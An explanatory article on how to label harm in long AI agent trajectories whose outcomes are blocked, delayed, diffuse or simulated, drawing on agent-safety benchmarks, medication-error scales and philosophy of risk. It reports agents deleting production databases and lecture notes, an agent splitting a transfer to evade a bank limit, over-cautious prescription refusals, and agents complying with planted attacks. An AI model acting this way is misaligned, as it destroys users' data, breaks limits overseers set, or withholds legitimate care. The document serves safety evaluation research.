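# Judging harm in long agent trajectories when the outcomes cannot safely be observed

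## What is an agent trajectory, and why can its outcome be out of reach?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools over many steps. Besides producing text as a chatbot does, it can run code, send an email, place an order or delete a file. Each request it makes to a piece of software is a tool call. The software does the work and returns a reply, which the model reads before choosing its next call, and this repeats until the model finishes or a person steps in. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, defines agents in much the same way. In the study, the median stretch of work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran past 45 minutes, long enough for many tool calls.

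The full record of one run is its trajectory: the instructions, the messages, the tool calls and whatever the tools returned. *HINTBench*, a test of how well auditors spot risky steps when nobody is attacking the agent, gives the idea a formal shape. *HINTBench* (2026) treats a trajectory of $T$ steps as a chain of triples, one for each step:

$(s_t, a_t, o_t)$ for $t = 1, \ldots, T$

where $s_t$ is the agent's state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action it takes and $o_t$ is what comes back. The auditor reads all of this and returns a single label $y$, which is 1 for an unsafe trajectory and 0 for a safe one, along with a list of the risky steps. Because a model's output varies, a second attempt at the same task gives a different trajectory, so the label belongs to one run and not to the agent as such.

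The environment state is separate from the record and consists of the files, accounts, databases or physical things that the agent's actions can change. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for people who build tests, illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The agent may end its run by saying that it has booked the flight, but what matters is whether a reservation exists in the database. Anthropic calls this final state of the environment the "outcome". For judging harm, the term has to extend to what finally happens to people or property because of the run. If the reservation is missing, that is part of the environment state, and the outcome is that a traveller is stranded at the gate. A script can check the database for the reservation, but no one has written one that checks what happened to the traveller.

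Several groups need trajectories labeled for harm, either by a person (a rater) or by a language model (a judge model). Test builders need them to find out whether judges can tell safe runs from unsafe ones. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,000 trajectories for this purpose, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, averaging nine turns each. Companies need labels to review deployed agents. Anthropic, for example, had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls for risk on a scale from 1 to 10, and found that 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. People who train safety classifiers need labels as training data. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which tries to detect harmful runs from a language model's internal states, uses six collections totaling 9,487 trajectories, 3,996 of them unsafe. These collections don't all define "unsafe" the same way. In one, a run is unsafe if the agent completes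 a task that an attacker has planted in material it reads, and in another, if a checkpoint in a working tool environment records an unsafe action. A classifier learns the definition its labels use, along with any labeling mistakes.

### Why the outcome goes unseen

An outcome can be missing because taking the action would be unacceptable, someone blocked the action, the effect comes later, the effect is spread thinly over many people or runs, or the run was a simulation. More than one of these reasons often applies.

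Deletion is an obvious example of an action nobody would run just to see what happens. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, a sports competition show, weeks before release. The backup system had also failed, so the makers have to recut the whole season from raw footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The account of the agent's role comes from a newspaper's sources, while the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor", not AI.

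Two other deletions from 2026 suggest that the command alone is not enough to predict the outcome without running the experiment. On 24 April a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, erased the production database and its backups with one call to the cloud provider, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* adds that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, which is why one call could erase both. That sounds at least as bad as the Swedish case, yet the provider's chief executive helped to restore data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), though getting the business running again took 30 hours. In November, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes during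 a job that was supposed to renumber pages, as described in Cross (2026), *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*. The professor got the files back because Dropbox kept old versions where the agent could not reach them. The syllabus was recovered and the Swedish season was lost because of where the spare copies were and whether they worked, and a trajectory may not record either.

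Blocked actions are a more common reason that outcomes go unobserved. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%. Most of those interruptions have nothing to do with danger (the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction), so an interruption is weak evidence that harm was coming. But it does prevent anyone from seeing what the next step would have done. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only violating actions that the agent executed, not those that it merely proposed or that something blocked, and drops unresolved runs from the denominator if they show no other violation. That rule is sensible for measuring what agents did, but it gives an agent whose destructive commands were all blocked the same clean score as an agent that never issued one.

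A medical pilot in Utah shows the same gap across a whole programme. Under an agreement with the state, a system from the company Doctronic has handled renewals of existing prescriptions since January 2026. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When they did not agree, they asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But a licensed practitioner was authorising every request at the time, so this record reflects the AI and the doctors together, and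 what the AI's decisions would have led to on their own is unknown.

Some effects appear only after monitoring ends. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which asked the state to suspend the pilot, warned that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment "for months or years". The agreement runs for twelve months, and the company's final report is due thirty days after that. A renewal in month ten that harms the patient in month twenty will appear in the data as a success. Li and colleagues include delay in their test trajectories by planting a risk early that takes effect several turns later. Those effects still occur before the record ends, while harm from a real prescription may not appear until after it.

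Diffuse effects are even harder to observe, because they can't be seen in a single run, however long one waits. The Utah system also refused 28% of requests, and Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians thought 31% of the refusals they reviewed were "overly cautious". Suppose that each needless refusal leaves a patient without tablets for two or three days. This would be a nuisance for almost everyone, but over a million such refusals it might put some people in hospital. A judge could read all million trajectories without finding one that contains the harm.

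Finally, there may be no real outcome to find. Anthropic cannot tell whether the financial trades Claude orders go through or are simulated, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample are tests. The trajectories in *ATBench* are simulated by design. A planner chooses in advance which risk will appear, where, and whether the run will end safely, and other programs then write the tool calls and replies. Each unsafe trajectory is labeled with a "real-world harm", such as privacy or financial harm, although no real person was harmed. Li and colleagues reasonably chose simulation because real trajectories can be expensive, sensitive or unsafe to collect, but the invented tool replies may not resemble real ones closely enough.

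### The clinic's prescription agent

In an invented case, a clinic hands its queue of repeat prescriptions to an agent, which works through it for 80 steps, opening files, checking dates and preparing orders. It renews one patient's prescription for warfarin, a blood thinner. A few steps later it finds two entries for the same blood test in that patient's file, takes the second for a duplicate and cancels it. But the first entry is for a test the patient has already had, which the agent could have checked in the laboratory's system but did not. After step 80 a pharmacist halts the run while the renewal and the cancellation are still in the clinic's outgoing queue, so neither is sent.

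The cancelled test matters because warfarin can cause major or fatal bleeding. Its US label, *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, calls for regular monitoring of INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots, in every patient who takes it. Other drugs and changes in diet can shift the reading. Renewing the prescription and cancelling the test look routine in the record, but together they would have left the patient taking the tablets with no check on their effect. The laboratory might have called to ask why the test was cancelled, the patient's INR might have stayed steady, or the patient might have had a bleed weeks later. Nobody is going to send the orders to find out, and even sending them would give no answer for weeks.

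Some real systems are close to this example. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists the drugs that the AI may renew, including two newer blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban, but not warfarin. The AI is supposed to ask whether the patient has completed the appropriate laboratory tests. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group critical of the pilot, lists overdue laboratory work among the things that call for individual judgment at renewal. The agreement also provides for a language model to review all patient interactions for quality and safety, so a judge model would be reading records much like the invented one. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state's experiment covered pilots from four companies by October 2026, so there will be more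 such records.

### Recall and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a judge does. Suppose the clinic has 100 finished runs, 10 of them harmful, and a judge model flags 17 of the 100.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless runs | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of harmful runs that the judge flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. Even at these rates, 9 of the 17 flags are wrong, because harmless runs are so much more common.

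Recall and the false alarm rate need to be read together, since a judge that flags everything has perfect recall. On *ATBench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 87% of the unsafe trajectories, but the precision that Li and colleagues report for it (the share of its flags that were right) implies that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash caught 71% of the unsafe trajectories and flagged roughly 18% of the safe ones. The better choice for a clinic depends on how much worse it is to miss a bleed than to spend an hour of a pharmacist's time on a false alarm.

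But every cell in the table depends on the right-hand column. Someone had to know that exactly 10 runs were harmful before anyone could score the judge, and that knowledge is the reference label. The halted warfarin run has no reference label, so we can't tell which row it belongs in.

To label the warfarin case, a judge needs three things that a visible outcome would have helped to settle. The first is a definition of harm that says whether an order that never left the building can count and, if so, what the agent's conduct should be compared with. The second is an estimate of what would have happened if the pharmacist had not stepped in, including how likely the laboratory was to notice, how likely a bleed was without the test, and how bad it would have been. The third is a way to check the label afterwards. Anthropic advises builders to calibrate model graders against human experts, which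 works well for the flight-booking agent because somebody can check the database when the grader and the expert disagree. If two pharmacists disagree about the warfarin patient, there is no record of what would have happened for them to check.

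## Should a label record harm done, risk taken or a rule broken?

The pharmacist stopped the warfarin renewal and the test cancellation before either left the clinic. The label for this run depends on what the rater means by "unsafe". The word could mean that the run hurt somebody, that it might have, that the agent tried a harmful step and failed, that the agent exceeded its permissions, or that the agent meant to do harm.

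| Meaning of "unsafe" | What has to be true | The clinic run |
|---|---|---|
| Realised harm | Someone ended up worse off because of the run | No, since neither order went out |
| Risked harm | The actions made harm more likely | Yes, though much less so if a pharmacist always checks the queue |
| Failed attempt | The agent took a harmful step and something stopped it | Yes, for the cancellation |
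| Broken permission | The agent did something that its instructions or the clinic's rules did not allow | Depends on whether the clinic let it cancel tests as well as renew prescriptions |
| Bad intent | The agent aimed at harm | No sign of it in the record |

Risk and failed attempts can each occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse. If both orders had gone out and the patient had stayed well, the agent would have risked harm without failing at anything. If an agent tries to wipe a database but the command only reaches an empty test server, the agent has made a failed attempt with almost no risk to anyone.

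An agent can break a rule without harming anyone. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two older open models in a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums to get round the limit. One agent, told to move $2,000 as an internal correction, sent $1,000 twice. The money reached the right account, but the agent had broken the ban on splitting.

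Intent is the hardest of the five to infer from a record. Yu and colleagues describe a blocked transfer as "intent only", but a model that misreads the limit produces the same blocked call as one that tries to evade it.

### Counting only what happened

The strictest rules in current use count only concrete harmful results. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, gave agents 300 desktop tasks with innocent instructions, such as forwarding a document that turns out to contain passwords. For each task, annotators listed the actions that would count as a successful attack, and a run is labelled unsafe only if one of them produces a concrete harmful outcome. An agent that opens a phishing site but submits no personal information is labelled safe. Similarly, *Workerville* (2026) counts a leak only if protected content is "observably exposed", not if the agent merely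 requested it or tried to send it.

Ding and colleagues chose their rule because it leaves less to judgment, and it does seem to. A judge model that applied the annotations to 250 tasks closely matched human experts. Its kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.945 for one agent and 0.864 for another. However, the "outcomes" the rule counts are completed harmful actions rather than actual harm to people. The phishing sites are replicas, so nobody loses a password. In the other 50 tasks, which involve fake pop-ups, the attack succeeds if the agent clicks the button that signals trust, and the label comes from the coordinates of the click.

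The clinic run is safe under this rule, as is a run in which the agent tries to cancel every blood test in the clinic but the pharmacist catches the attempt in time.

An outcome-only rule also gives agents credit for incompetence. Ding and colleagues therefore report a second number, the share of tasks that an agent attempts, meaning that it doesn't explicitly refuse. The open-source agents attempted every task, but one of them, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, did the harm in only 8 of the 13 tasks that involved malicious code. An outcome-only rule would count the other five as good behaviour.

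*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, deals with this by sorting each dangerous moment into a safe action, an unsafe action or no useful action. The three shares add up to 1, so

harmless share = 1 − unsafe share = safe share + no-useful-action share.

Suppose an agent faces 100 such moments, chooses safely in 50, unsafely in 20 and does nothing relevant in 30. Counting those 30 as harmless makes the agent look harmless 80% of the time. Among the 70 moments in which it did anything relevant, it chose safely in 50, or about 71%. Nobody knows how a more capable version would handle the other 30.

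Yu and colleagues tried to measure the gap between attempts and effects by running the same prompts in a bank that blocks forbidden transfers and in one that allows them. On prompts that required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases in the blocking bank and completed one in 41% of cases in the permissive bank. They attribute the difference to execution constraints, which is hard to reconcile with a bank that is supposed to let violations through. The two figures also come from separate runs, so the model may have behaved differently in each. The figures are better evidence that the choice of measure matters than of how many attempts a block conceals.

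### Judging a step by what it would do

The alternative is to label an action by its likely effect, which works even if someone blocks the action. In *OSGuard* (2026), a test for computer-use agents, annotators see the user's instruction, the current screen and one proposed action. The action is unsafe if executing it "would cause or materially enable" a consequential side effect beyond what the task requires. An action that strays from the task without creating a material risk is labelled "unrelated". Cancelling the warfarin patient's test fits the definition of unsafe, but to recognise this an annotator would have to know that the patient takes warfarin and that the first entry was for a test already done, and the screen at that moment may show neither fact.

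*AURA-Eval* (2026) uses the narrower criterion of whether an action avoids the particular risk described in the test case's reference explanation. This keeps raters from arguing about outside policies, but it misses any danger that nobody thought of. If the explanation for the clinic case were about renewing a drug the patient no longer takes, cancelling the patient's test would pass.

In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) were building software to stop an agent before a bad step, so they needed to know where a run goes wrong as well as whether it does. They mark the "first hazard step", the first action in the run that, if it went ahead, would have a definite dangerous result or leave the environment in a dangerous state. Where a dataset has no reliable step labels, GPT-5.1 suggests them, two people review them independently, and adjudication settles any disagreements.

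The reviewers count only concrete hazards, not actions that merely look sensitive. They mark the earliest step that is unsafe by itself, based on the evidence in the record. If they cannot reliably identify that step from the record, the run keeps its overall label but is excluded from the timing measures.

The choice is awkward in the clinic run. The renewal is safe as long as the test goes ahead, so the second principle points to the cancellation, which would leave the patient on warfarin without a check. But the agent's real mistake was not looking in the laboratory's system before it cancelled, and that omission can't be labelled by step number because there is no step to number.

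Lin and colleagues had reviewers label runs from three datasets. Across the datasets, reviewers agreed on the exact step in 79.6% to 88.1% of runs, and to within one step in 89.6% to 95.1%. That agreement is decent, but not enough for timing measures. On the dataset with the lowest agreement, the software's average lead over the hazard was only 0.61 steps, so moving a label by one step could turn an early warning into a late one. Leaving out runs with no recoverable step also biases the timing measures towards clear-cut cases, and probably underrepresents harm that builds up gradually.

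### Words, evidence and effects

Tian, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SafeClawBench*, measured how often different definitions disagree about the same tasks. They gave five models 600 attack scenarios under four system prompts, three of which contained protective instructions, for 12,000 responses in all. They then checked for harm at three levels:

- **In words.** GPT-5.4 judged whether the response went along with the attacker's goal.
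- **In audit evidence.** For responses that did, an audit looked for signs of harm in the text itself, such as a planted secret, explicit access to protected data, a commitment to an unsafe action or a corrupted memory.
- **In the sandbox.** In separate runs with working tools, scripts checked for harmful changes to files, emails, databases and the like.

The models went along with the attacker in 1,834 responses, and the audit found evidence of harm in 959 of those, just over half. The proportion varies a lot by model. Without protective instructions, GPT-5.5 went along 143 times, with evidence of harm in 40 of those responses, while Claude Opus 4.7 went along 54 times, with evidence of harm in 32. GPT-5.5 therefore looks far worse when we count how often each model went along, but only slightly worse when we count responses with evidence of harm.

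In 291 of the 347 cases of sandbox harm, the model's text had passed the first check, but so had most responses overall. Sandbox harm occurred in 3.1% of the cases that failed the text check (56 of 1,834) and 2.9% of those that passed (291 of 10,166). Across the whole set, what a model wrote about a case was almost no help in predicting what it would do in that case with tools.

Tian and colleagues caution that the text and sandbox results come from separate calls with different prompts and tools, so they don't show a model refusing an action and then taking it in the same run. Without protective instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 did best and Kimi K2.5 did worst on both checks. A text check may therefore be good enough for choosing between models but a poor way to label a single run.

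Each level misses some harms. The text check can't detect what tools do, and the audit covers only responses that failed the text check. The sandbox leaves out some harms that depend on a long history or outside services, such as a bleed weeks after a cancelled test.

### Is exposure to risk already a harm?

An outcome-only rule counts a near miss as harmless. Some philosophers think this is wrong because exposing someone to risk can itself harm them. They debate cases of "pure risk", where the danger never materialises and the person never learns of it. The warfarin patient is in roughly that position if nobody tells them about the halted run.

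*Is Risk a Harm?* (Finkelstein, 2003) argues that pure risk is a harm because people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and imposing one sets back that interest. John Oberdiek reaches the same conclusion by appealing to autonomy. If someone lays a trap on a path, walkers have one fewer safe option, even if nobody steps in it.

Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, replies that a risk can't interfere with anyone's interests. Suppose Beth secretly aims a revolver at Adam and pulls the trigger, reasonably believing that one of its six chambers holds a bullet. The cartridge is actually a blank. The one-in-six risk existed only in Beth's mind, so it didn't interfere with Adam's interests.

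Rowe's second case involves real chance. A machine spins twenty lottery balls and will fire a gun at Adam if number 13 comes out. Any harm from the risk would have to begin while the balls are spinning, because there is no risk before the machine starts and the matter is settled once a ball is out. But if a perfect predictor knew that 13 would not come up, someone looking after Adam's interests with that knowledge would pay nothing to stop the machine. Rowe therefore denies that the risk itself harms Adam, but still thinks that Beth acts wrongly in both cases.

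Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, answers that the probability that matters is the one an ideally informed reasoner would give. Like temperature, it depends on facts about the world and not on what Beth believes, so it can set back Adam's interest in safety without his knowing. If a perfect predictor is possible, the chance of 13 was zero and Adam faced no risk. Otherwise, the spinning balls harm him. This answers Rowe, but it seems to have a drawback. If perfect prediction is possible, any harm that didn't happen had no chance of happening, so there are no pure risks to count.

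In *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, Bowen (2022) objects to both arguments for treating risk as harm. People usually want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid the harm, so frustrating their wish to avoid risk does no extra damage. And babies have no autonomy in Oberdiek's sense, yet it would be odd if exposing an adult to danger were harmful and exposing a baby were not.

Bowen's other objection matters more to anyone who adds up labels. Two people face an electric shock that counts as 100 units of harm, one with a 50% chance of getting it and the other with a 25% chance. If risk is itself a harm, in proportion to its probability, they have already suffered 50 and 25 units. If both then get the shock, the totals are 150 and 125, although the shock was the same. Finkelstein answers that the harm of the outcome absorbs the harm of the risk, so both totals are 100. But then the shock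 adds only 50 units for the first person and 75 for the second, which is just as odd. Bowen concludes that risk matters morally for some reason other than being a harm. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou says the dominant view has been that exposure to risk is not itself a harm, and argues against that view.

If Finkelstein is right, the warfarin patient may count as harmed, and a harm rate that leaves out near misses is too low. If Rowe and Bowen are right, near misses should be recorded separately from harms. Bowen's arithmetic is a good reason to record them separately in either case. Suppose 1,000 patients each run a 1% risk of a bleed that counts as 100 units of harm, and ten of them have one. The bleeds add up to 1,000 units, and so do the risks (1,000 × 1% × 100), so a combined total of 2,000 counts the same danger twice.

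Many agent tests resemble Rowe's blank cartridge. An agent that deletes a customer database in a sandbox has put nobody at risk, however dangerous the command looked from inside the run. A rater who records risked harm therefore has to say whose information the probability is based on. The second entry looked like a duplicate based on what the clinic's agent had read, so cancelling it seemed to carry little risk, but the risk was much larger given what the laboratory's system would have shown.

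### How likely and how bad

The usual way to put a number on risked harm is to multiply:

expected harm = $p \times m$

where $p$ is the probability of the harm and $m$ is its magnitude. Take two errors in the clinic's queue. One has a 50% chance of costing a patient a wasted trip, which counts as 2 units. The other has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing the patient, which counts as 10,000. Both score 1.

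The clinic would want to treat the two cases very differently. The wasted trips will show up in the first week's complaints. The death probably won't show up in 1,000 runs, since the chance of seeing none is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. The death's score is also much less certain. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 could easily be ten times too low, which would raise the score from 1 to 10, while the score for the wasted trip can at most double. A single rating from 1 to 10, like the one Claude gave to tool calls in Anthropic's study, hides the same differences.

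NCC MERP (2022), a US council on medication errors, publishes an index that grades severity alone, from A to I. Category A covers circumstances that could cause an error, and B covers errors that did not reach the patient. In C and D, the error reached the patient but did no harm, although in D someone had to monitor the patient or step in. E to H cover harm, from temporary injury to emergencies that call for life support, and I covers errors that may have contributed to a death.

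Because the index grades actual outcomes, every intercepted error is graded B. A missing vitamin and a tenfold overdose get the same grade if a pharmacist catches both, and the clinic run is also a B. For many errors, the grade therefore omits how much harm they could have caused. Of 41,296 errors that 184 US facilities reported for 2000, 31% never reached a patient, according to Relias Media's *MedMARx report may aid in error prevention*.

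To grade what an intercepted error could have done, someone has to imagine that it got through. For such cases, AHRQ's *Categories of Medication Error Classification*, a US health agency's version of the scale, defines category F as an error that "could have caused" temporary harm requiring a hospital stay. Its example is warfarin ordered daily for a patient who takes it every other day. The clinic run might also be an F, because a cancelled test could let an equally dangerous effect go unnoticed.

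Experts find it hard to judge how much harm an error would have done if nobody had caught it. Hermanspann, Schoberer and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, studied 118 errors that a hospital pharmacist had caught in 3,012 orders for intravenous feeding. Three specialists in newborn care graded each error as if it had reached the child. All three agreed on only 20% of the errors, and they put all of those in C, the mildest category available. At least two agreed on 72%. For an order with 43% too much potassium chloride, the three chose C, D and F, which range from no harm to a hospital stay.

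Hermanspann and colleagues attribute the spread in the specialists' grades partly to the difficulty of judging the hypothetical effect of an error that never reached anyone. They left errors without a majority grade out of the main analysis, much as Lin and colleagues did with unclear steps. This probably introduces a similar bias, because the specialists agreed most readily about errors that hardly mattered.

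Agreement within one panel does not guarantee that another would agree. In *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors*, an expert panel reached consensus on 42 of 47 errors but matched the original classifiers on only 25, with a kappa of 0.34. The panel rated most of the errors as more severe than the original classifiers had.

The letters also leave out probability. *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews* uses a separate probability score alongside the index, and a label for the clinic run could do the same. Its severity might be an F, but its probability is harder to score because it depends on what the laboratory would have done next and how the patient's blood would have responded.

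## Harmful compared with what?

If the warfarin orders had gone out and the patient had bled, most people would say that the agent harmed the patient. People on warfarin sometimes bleed even when every blood test goes ahead, so a rater who blames the cancelled test has to believe that this patient would have been better off if the agent had not cancelled it. That judgment requires a baseline, which is the action or outcome the rater compares with what the agent did.

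Philosophers call this view the counterfactual comparative account of harm. An action harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it. But "without it" could mean that the agent did nothing, did its job properly or did something else.

### A formula for harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a formula for software that makes decisions. If an agent takes action $a$ in circumstances $x$ and the outcome is $y$, the harm is

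$h = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y) \times \max\{0,\ U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}$

- $\bar a$ is the default action, which serves as the baseline. Whoever uses the formula has to choose it.
- $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that would have followed the default action, and $y^*$ stands for each value it might have taken.
- $P(\ldots)$ is the probability of that value, given everything known about the real case. The real outcome counts as evidence here, since a patient who bled may be someone who bleeds easily.
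- $U$ measures how good an outcome is for the person affected.
- $\max\{0, \ldots\}$ keeps the difference if the default would have been better and replaces it with 0 if it would have been worse.

For each outcome that the default might have led to, the formula calculates how much better it would have been than what happened. It then averages these losses, weighted by their probability. To estimate harm before acting, one averages again over the action's possible outcomes.

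Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% of patients survive with either treatment. If the default is no treatment, and survival counts as 1 and death as 0, a treatment's harm is the probability that a patient dies with it but would have lived without it.

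For treatment 1 this is 0, because everyone who dies on it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills people through an allergy, and Richens and colleagues assume that the allergy has nothing to do with how well someone resists the disease. Half of the allergic patients would therefore have recovered by themselves, and the harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. For 100 patients:

| | Would live untreated | Would die untreated | Total |
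|---|---|---|---|
| Live on treatment 2 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Die on treatment 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Treatment 1 saves 30 people and kills nobody, while Treatment 2 saves 40 and kills 10 who would have lived, so both have a net gain of 30 lives. The formula counts only losses because, if gains to some patients could cancel losses to others, the two treatments would score the same and the formula would only compare average outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in average outcome.

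### Why survival rates cannot settle it

A trial of treatment 2 would reveal the totals in the table but not the four numbers inside it, because no patient can both take the treatment and go without it. Let $h$ be the number of patients, out of 100, whom the treatment kills and who would otherwise have lived. Given the totals, $20 - h$ patients die either way, $50 - h$ live either way, and the treatment saves $30 + h$. None of the four numbers can be negative, so $h$ can be anything from 0 to 20.

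$h$ is 0 if the allergy strikes only people who would have died of the disease, and 20 if it strikes only people who would have recovered. The figure of 10 comes from assuming that the allergy and the disease are unrelated, but the same survival rates fit all three cases. A trial of treatment 1 would also produce the same totals. We know that its harm is 0 only from the example's description of how it works.

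The same reasoning gives limits for any action with a good and a bad outcome. The people harmed must all be among those who would have done well under the default, and also among those who do badly after the action, so there can't be more of them than there are in the smaller group. And if more people do well under the default than after the action, the action must have harmed at least the difference. Therefore

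$\max\{0,\ P(\text{good by default}) - P(\text{good after action})\} \le h \le \min\{P(\text{good by default}),\ P(\text{bad after action})\}$

where $h$ is now a probability.

Suppose the warfarin patient has a 4% risk of a serious bleed over the next few months without the test and a 1% risk with it. (These numbers are invented.) The default is to renew the prescription and keep the test. The harm from sending the cancellation is then at least 4% − 1% = 3% and at most 4%. It is exactly 3% if the test never causes a bleed. It could be higher because a test result can lead a doctor to raise the dose, which might cause bleeds in a few patients who would have been fine without the test.

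Watching the outcome would not remove the uncertainty. If the orders had gone out and the patient had bled, there would still be up to a 25% chance that the patient would have bled without the cancellation.

The range is much narrower for the clinic than for treatment 2 because the default is much safer. The range can never be wider than the risk under the default, which is 1% for the patient with a test and 50% for the patient with an untreated disease. This helps people who label agents' office work, where defaults such as leaving a file alone or asking a colleague are usually close to safe.

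### Should anyone use a number that no trial can measure?

Statisticians who work on medical decisions disagree about this. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) contrasts counterfactual harm with interventionist harm, which occurs when patients with the same known characteristics do worse on average with a treatment than without it. A trial can measure this directly. In the clinic, the cancellation raises the risk from 1% to 4%, so it is harmful in this sense, and we can judge that without knowing which patients would have bled anyway.

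Their argument comes from medical ethics. When trials show that two treatments are equally good on average, doctors may use either, even though each probably kills a few patients who would have survived on the other. A doctor who picks either one has met the standard of due care. If "first, do no harm" requires only due care, it can't refer to counterfactual harm.

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl take the other side. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern describe their position as giving the probability of harm more weight than the probability of benefit. It seems to imply a rule of the form

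treat only if $P(\text{benefit}) > (1 + \lambda) \times P(\text{harm})$

where $\lambda$ expresses how much worse it is to kill a patient than to fail to save one. If $\lambda$ is 0, the rule reduces to comparing averages, which is the standard practice that Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, defend.

The treatment example shows why critics worry. For someone with $\lambda = 2$, who counts a killing as three times as bad as a failure to save, the decision depends on what share of patients treatment 2 harms, and the trial does not determine that share. If the treatment harms 10% of patients, it benefits 40%, which is more than 3 × 10%, so this person should use it. If it harms 20%, it benefits 50%, which is less than 3 × 20%, so they should not.

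Mueller and Pearl's best answer is that other data can narrow the range. As Sarvet and Stensrud explain, records of ordinary practice contain information that a trial lacks, because doctors and patients choose treatments for reasons. Suppose that giving treatment 2 to everyone kills 20%, but only 12% die in ordinary practice, where doctors decide who gets it. Doctors must then be saving at least 8% of patients by withholding it, so at least 8% would die with the treatment and live without it. The share of patients harmed is therefore between 8% and 20%, whereas the trial alone would allow anything from 0 to 20%. This improvement requires the trial and the records to cover the same kind of patients.

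In their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud respond to Mueller and Pearl's complaint that they would let rational people ignore counterfactuals. They argue that analyses with and without counterfactuals always agree about harm, so supporters of either would make the same decisions in "uncontroversial settings". This is hard to reconcile with Richens and colleagues' example of two treatments that have the same average survival but differ in counterfactual harm, unless that example counts as controversial.

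The choice of measure can affect real decisions. Richens and colleagues built a model from trials of the antipsychotic aripiprazole and found that a dose slightly below the one with the largest average effect would cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the effect by only 2%. But the 90% figure depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would have done without the drug, which the trials can't check. For the clinic run, the dispute hardly matters, since one side would say 3% and the other between 3% and 4%.

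### Causes and default outcomes

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, think that the trouble with the counterfactual account lies in its idea of causation. It treats an action as a cause only if the outcome would have been different without it. They replace this with a definition from the literature on causal models, and compare outcomes with a default level of welfare instead of a default action. An action harms someone if:

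- the person ends up below the default level, and
- taking this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

One tests for causation by imagining the alternative action and checking whether the better outcome follows. In doing so, one may hold other facts as they actually were, even if the alternative action would have changed them.

In one of their examples, two camps stand close together, one of refugees and one of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. A military drone bombs the refugees' camp without clearly identifying it first. If the drone had held its fire, the rebels would have killed the same people, so the bombing counts as harmless if it is simply compared with doing nothing. Philosophers call this kind of case pre-emption. Beckers and colleagues' definition holds fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody. Without the bomb, the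 refugees would then have lived, so the bombing harmed them.

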